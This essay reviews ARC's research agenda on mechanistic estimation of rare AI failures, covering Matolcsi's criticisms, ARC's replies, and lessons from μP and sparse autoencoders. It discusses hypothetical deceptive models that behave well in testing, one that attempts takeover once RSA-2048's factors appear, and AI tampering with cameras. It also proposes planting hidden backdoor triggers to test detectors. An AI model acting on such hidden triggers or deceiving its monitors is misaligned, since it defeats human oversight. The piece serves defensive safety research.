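Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He volunteered to write up its plans for the public, but never felt that he could present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu. After he left, he published his doubts instead. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he says that either the research direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstands some of its basics after more than a year of trying. ARC links to his posts from its website.

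Matolcsi doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation. His most worrying possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. According to the conjecture, one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but researchers at ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. That leaves ARC committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He calls this "an awkward thing to be a foundation belief in an alignment agenda".

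Matolcsi's biggest worry is what he calls empirical regularities. When GPT-2 is given "Barack", it continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves American history, which isn't in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact about the training data. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation could also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which a deceptive model would make true in testing. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

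ARC's plan at the time was to avoid drawing a line and to give the search for explanations a limited amount of compute to use on whatever was most important. Matolcsi objects that nobody knew how to measure importance. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would normally count as better. But a search that rewarded such improvements could use all its compute on physics that the model never learned, and never reach the deception.

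Explanations also have to cover things outside the model. If a model succeeds because it uses a Python interpreter, searches the internet or asks people for help, its success depends on facts about them. People often explain such facts by goals, as when they say there is food in the shop because competent employees want to keep the shelves full. But the explanation "the cameras will show a diamond because a capable AI wants them to" fits an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras equally well.

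Matolcsi gives the ambitious version of the plan about a 0% chance of success, while he recalls his colleagues usually saying 10–20%. He compares ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one group laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. He still thinks the work might produce useful techniques.

### ARC's replies

One ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi in 2025 that the agenda could succeed without its full plan, because a framework that really explained neural networks would quite likely be useful for something. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that ARC can't avoid empirical regularities in any realistic application, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

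A much longer reply followed in 2026, apparently from Christiano, since the writer mentions being back at ARC. He says ARC has changed its position on what needs explaining. In 2025, it would have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a fact about a chess-playing network that needed no explanation. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much less likely the network is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than someone who plays out a set of games. Only facts about unknown input data may remain unexplained.

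This also changes how ARC would deal with unimportant details. The explanation would no longer be a list of answers to chosen questions. It would be about as long as the network's own list of parameters and would describe all the structure that training had put there. The estimator would work out unstructured details with its own compute, just as it could check the 1,024 input combinations of a circuit that had no further pattern. (A very specific question might need some extra advice, about as long as the question itself.)

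ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data that account for the model's performance. The fact "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a language model. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model it describes, so a learning process that favours simple facts shouldn't choose it. The writer doesn't claim to solve the problem of AI systems that build other AI systems. An aligned system might still fail to align its successor, just as human researchers might.

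This answers the worry about where to draw the line by replacing a vague boundary with a reasonably clear one. As the writer acknowledges, it also makes the plan harder to carry out. ARC now has to explain all the learned structure in a network, and nobody has yet shown that this is feasible for a trained network with a few hundred parameters. Deciding which facts about the data to learn also brings back part of the old problem. Matolcsi replied only that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the details, so nobody has yet criticized the new position the way he criticized the old one.

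### If the estimators worked

Some objections would remain even if ARC could explain any network. Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Once someone factors it, the system will recognise the answer and attempt a takeover. Before then, any distribution of test inputs that people can write down will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be astronomically small, and training against it would have practically no effect. ARC acknowledges the problem and hopes that more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation will solve it.

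In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi argues that a deceptive model may never act for an unusual reason. It might behave well in training to gain power, and later betray its developers for the same reason. A definition of "the usual reason" narrow enough to exclude the betrayal might also exclude a lot of harmless behaviour in new situations.

Matolcsi describes one idea ARC had for separating tampering from a legitimate new defence, which was to remove half of the AI system's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. If the system really guards the diamond, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will agree about it. If the system is faking the pictures, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. The test fails when the robber is also trying to fake the pictures, because removing half of an honest system's actions would leave some cameras undefended.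 Their pictures would then disagree, and the test would wrongly flag the honest system as tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no solution for this case.

A commenter on Christiano's announcement questioned whether the facts that determine alignment are in the model at all. Whether an action is aligned depends on what people meant, what they were mistaken about and whom the action affects. Obeying an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, so a complete explanation of the model's computation wouldn't show which it was. ARC doesn't claim otherwise, and its estimator needs someone to define a bad outcome. Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

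In the same discussion, Christiano explained how he expects to manage without a definition of deception. The estimator would estimate how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would uncover something terrible, rather than report that a model is trying to take over. The estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins, but only if the investigation would find the evidence. If a takeover would leave no evidence, he says, ARC would have to return to the harder problem of defining the causes behind what people observe.

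## What would count as evidence that a method scales

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC may find out within 6 to 12 months if its bet has failed. That depends on knowing which results would count. People might cite a good result on a toy model class as evidence for any of these claims:

- The method works on that class. The evidence for this is a theorem, or a low average error on newly drawn members of the class, compared with random sampling at equal compute. Cumulant propagation meets this standard for wide random MLPs that aren't too deep.
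- The idea behind the method works on harder classes. This takes success on a class without one of the original relaxations, such as trained networks instead of random ones. Researchers also have to fix the method before they see the results, because a clever person can adapt almost any idea to one more example.
- The method works on frontier models. This takes estimates for frontier models themselves. Sampling can check some of them. Ten billion runs would include about 100 cases of a one-in-a-hundred-million failure, enough to measure its frequency to within about 10%. For much rarer failures, the only direct check is to plant one whose probability is known.

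Machine learning has some precedents for drawing conclusions about large trained networks from small or random ones. They turned out quite differently.

### Tuning large models on small ones

Before training a network, researchers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Trying many combinations on a very large model is too expensive, so it would be useful to tune a small model and copy its settings.

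When a network is set up in the usual way, a learning rate tuned at a small width doesn't work at a much larger one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) found that the best learning rate for an MLP changed by roughly a factor of ten when the width increased from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer.

They explain the problem with a very simple network, which multiplies an input x by a list U of n weights and then takes the dot product with another list V, giving the output (V · U)x. At the start, each weight in U has variance 1 and each weight in V has variance 1/n. One training step adds θ times V to U and θ times U to V, where θ doesn't depend on the width n. The new output contains the term θ(U · U)x, and U · U is about n because it is a sum of n squares. The same learning rate therefore changes the output about 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256.

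Their solution, the maximal update parametrization (μP), changes the initial weights and learning rates. In this example, it reduces the variance of V's initial weights to 1/n², divides V's learning rate by n and multiplies U's learning rate by n. The term above becomes θ(U · U)x/n, and the matching term from V is θn(V · V)x. Both are about θx, so neither depends on the width any more.

This calculation is about wide networks with random weights, but it helped to train large models. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison wasn't clean, because the model with the original settings was trained with a different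 type of attention by mistake, and the two models used different numerical precision. They also tuned a model with 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. This reduced the test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, while copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

A theory of random networks can be useful for trained ones, but later work suggests that μP works partly for a different reason than the theory gives. The theory assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs much more closely than the weights do, by a factor proportional to the square root of the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while training language models. The assumption held only briefly at the start of training, and then the factor fell to about 1 at every width.

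After the start of training, the updates prescribed by μP's theory were too small in wide networks. Learning rates transferred well only with a type of weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each step) that cancelled μP's adjustment. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and that an explicit warm-up can largely replace it.

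Settings that transfer across width also may not transfer across depth or training length. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings tuned on a 12-layer image model worked well on wider models but not on a substantially deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses μP for width but needs a separate rule for training length, under which the best learning rate halves when training lasts eight times as long. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer works mainly early in training unless the weight decay is also adjusted.

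There is a more basic reason why this precedent offers only limited support for ARC. Yang and colleagues point out that the best learning rate is a coarse property that stabilizes at a modest width, while the function the network computes keeps changing as the network gets wider. If it didn't, a large model would have no advantage over a small one. ARC wants to estimate how often a particular model fails, which depends on the details of that function. It therefore can't copy the answer from a small model, only reuse the procedure for finding it, and the success of μP doesn't show whether that will work.

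### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have already carried one idea, the superposition hypothesis, from toy networks to frontier models. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature a direction in the space of activations. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied the hypothesis in tiny networks.

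For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, its dot product is 1 with its own direction and −1/2 with each of the other two, which a ReLU turns into zero. If two are active at once, each comes out at half strength. The scheme therefore works well when few features are active at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the features. It learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers first tried this on small transformers and then scaled it up to models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

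The method ran on large models, but in 2025 several groups found that it didn't do what they had hoped. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts, and tested them on jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

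A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, although it still considers SAEs useful for exploring data and debugging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the performance of SAEs with simpler methods even on such tasks, including finding spurious correlations in a dataset. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

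A better toy test might have revealed the problem earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note that earlier tests on synthetic data typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for real models often have at least 32 times as many. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally look like a good result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

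The usual score measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, while the goal was to find the features. The features the SAEs missed were also the rare ones, which matter most to anyone looking for rare failures.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and find that the value of SAEs depends heavily on the task and the baseline. On one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction calculated from raw activations scored 84.5 and one calculated from SAE features scored 42.3, although the two were applied at different layers. They also warn that a feature can help control a model even if the model doesn't normally use it in the way researchers think.

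ARC wants accurate estimates, and its main score measures their error, so the score is closer to the actual goal than reconstruction was. But ARC can measure the error only where someone knows the right answer.

### A score that can't tell trained from random

A method can also score well on a trained network without capturing anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made copies of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

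SAEs were trained on the original networks and their random copies, and 100 features from each SAE were scored. To score each feature, a language model described what seemed to activate it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples also activated it. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

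The difference between trained and random networks shrank as the models grew. Someone who had validated the score only on small models could have wrongly concluded that it detected learned structure.

Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. This spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones, a difference the standard score didn't measure.

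Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar control on a trained model, keeping parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. One version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, so this version could still learn something.

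Mechanistic estimators need a control like this because they already work on some random networks. If a network has trained for only a short time, most of the variation in its weights is still random, and an estimator could do well while missing everything training added. One possible control is to shuffle the weights within each matrix of a trained network, which keeps their distribution but destroys the learned structure. If shuffling changes the network's average output, a good estimator should predict the change.

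### Tests for mechanistic estimators

ARC and its researchers have proposed some of the tests in this table for their own methods. The others are inferences from ARC's aims and the precedents above, and ARC has not agreed to them.

| Test | Result in favour | Result against | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow networks through training | With advice, the estimator still matches or beats sampling when training ends | It falls behind early on, and better advice doesn't help | Inferred from ARC's induction idea |
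| Predict error and cost before scaling up | Both follow the predicted law in width and depth | The error levels off, or the cost grows faster than predicted | Law for random networks: Wu and colleagues. Use on trained networks: inferred |
| Compare the cost of finding advice with the cost of training | The ratio stays roughly constant as networks grow | The ratio keeps rising | Standard: Christiano. Measurement: inferred |
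| Fix the method, then change the seed and architecture | It matches sampling on average without redesign | Each new network needs a new analysis | Seeds: ARC. Architectures: inferred |
| Plant rare failures without telling the estimator's designers | Estimates are close to the known probabilities and much lower for harmless copies | Both kinds of network get similar estimates | Inferred |

To test whether a method scales with training steps, researchers could train a small MLP to imitate another network on Gaussian inputs, where they could draw billions of samples for ground truth. They would save the network after 1, 10, 100 and more steps, and compare the estimator with sampling each time. They should continue to the end of training, because Kosson and colleagues found that an assumption can hold for the first steps but fail for most of the run.

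The network's internal features also have to change during training. A very wide network can learn a task while its hidden layers barely change, and a method designed for random weights might then keep working without handling any learned structure. Researchers could avoid this by using μP, which keeps the hidden layers learning as the width grows.

Wu and colleagues don't expect their current method to work throughout training. The test would show whether the method regains its advantage over sampling when it is given advice about the structure that training adds.

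For random networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues' theory predicts that, with K = 3, increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 reduces the squared error by a factor of 64 and multiplies the number of operations by 64.

Their conjecture about depth can be tested in the same way. It puts the error at no more than a constant times (L/n)³, and the factorized algorithm takes as many operations as a number of network runs roughly proportional to nL. At equal compute, the error of sampling is therefore proportional to 1/(nL). If the conjectured bound describes the actual error, the algorithm's advantage over sampling is proportional to

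n²/L⁴.

A network twice as deep has to be four times as wide for the algorithm to keep the same advantage over sampling. Keeping the ratio of depth to width, L/n, constant isn't enough, because sampling with the same compute as the algorithm also gets more runs as the network grows.

A trained network might follow a different law, which would be fine if researchers could fit that law to small networks and use it to predict the results for larger ones. They would have to vary width, depth and training length separately, since success with one is weak evidence of success with the others.

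A single network can't test Christiano's requirement that a method scale as well as training, because the test depends on how the compute needed to find good advice grows with training compute. Suppose it grows as training compute to the power of 1.2. When training compute increases a millionfold, the ratio of advice compute to training compute then increases by a factor of about 16. With a power of 1.5, the ratio increases by a factor of 1,000.

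The estimates' accuracy relative to sampling has to stay the same across all network sizes. The time and compute reported for the method should also include unsuccessful searches and analysis by hand. Otherwise, a method that relies on months of human analysis for each network could appear efficient.

**New seeds and architectures.** ARC recommends averaging over several seeds in its challenge on the 432-parameter network. This would be a good way to check a claim, made in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, that someone has calculated that network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The commenter reports that the calculation and random sampling both give 0.953019. An independent sample would typically need more than 100 billion runs to get this close to the true value, so the two figures may have come from the same inputs. Running the unchanged software on ARC's five other networks and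 comparing the results with new samples would be much more informative.

AlgZoo also contains transformers and networks trained on other tasks. Researchers could develop a method on the recurrent networks that find the second-largest number, then test it unchanged on the other models.

To test a method on planted failures, one team would build pairs of networks. One network in each pair would produce a harmful output only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it would fail with probability 10⁻¹². The other would compute the same conditions, but they would not be connected to the harmful output. In a million random runs, almost certainly neither network would produce the harmful output. A second team would then estimate each network's failure probability without knowing which was which.

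Some of the triggers should also be impossible to find by searching for inputs. For example, a network could fail only when a cryptographic hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. The probability of failure is about 10⁻²⁴, and importance sampling would return zero for both networks in the pair. A good mechanistic estimator should return about 10⁻²⁴ for the network with the trigger and zero for the other.

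Gradient descent is very unlikely to learn a hash function, so someone would have to write this trigger into the weights by hand. They could also scramble the finished weights, so a fair test would have to let the estimator follow the process that produced the network, as ARC plans to do. The estimator's designers could submit their software in advance, and the first team could run it while building or training each network, without telling the designers which networks contained a trigger.

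Planting a trigger through training would be closer to the problem ARC cares about, but the trained network might respond to inputs that only nearly meet the conditions, or fail to respond to some that meet them all. Its true failure probability would then differ from the planned one. The first team could measure most of the difference, because it would know the trigger and could sample inputs that meet all or some of the conditions, weighting each by how often it normally occurs.
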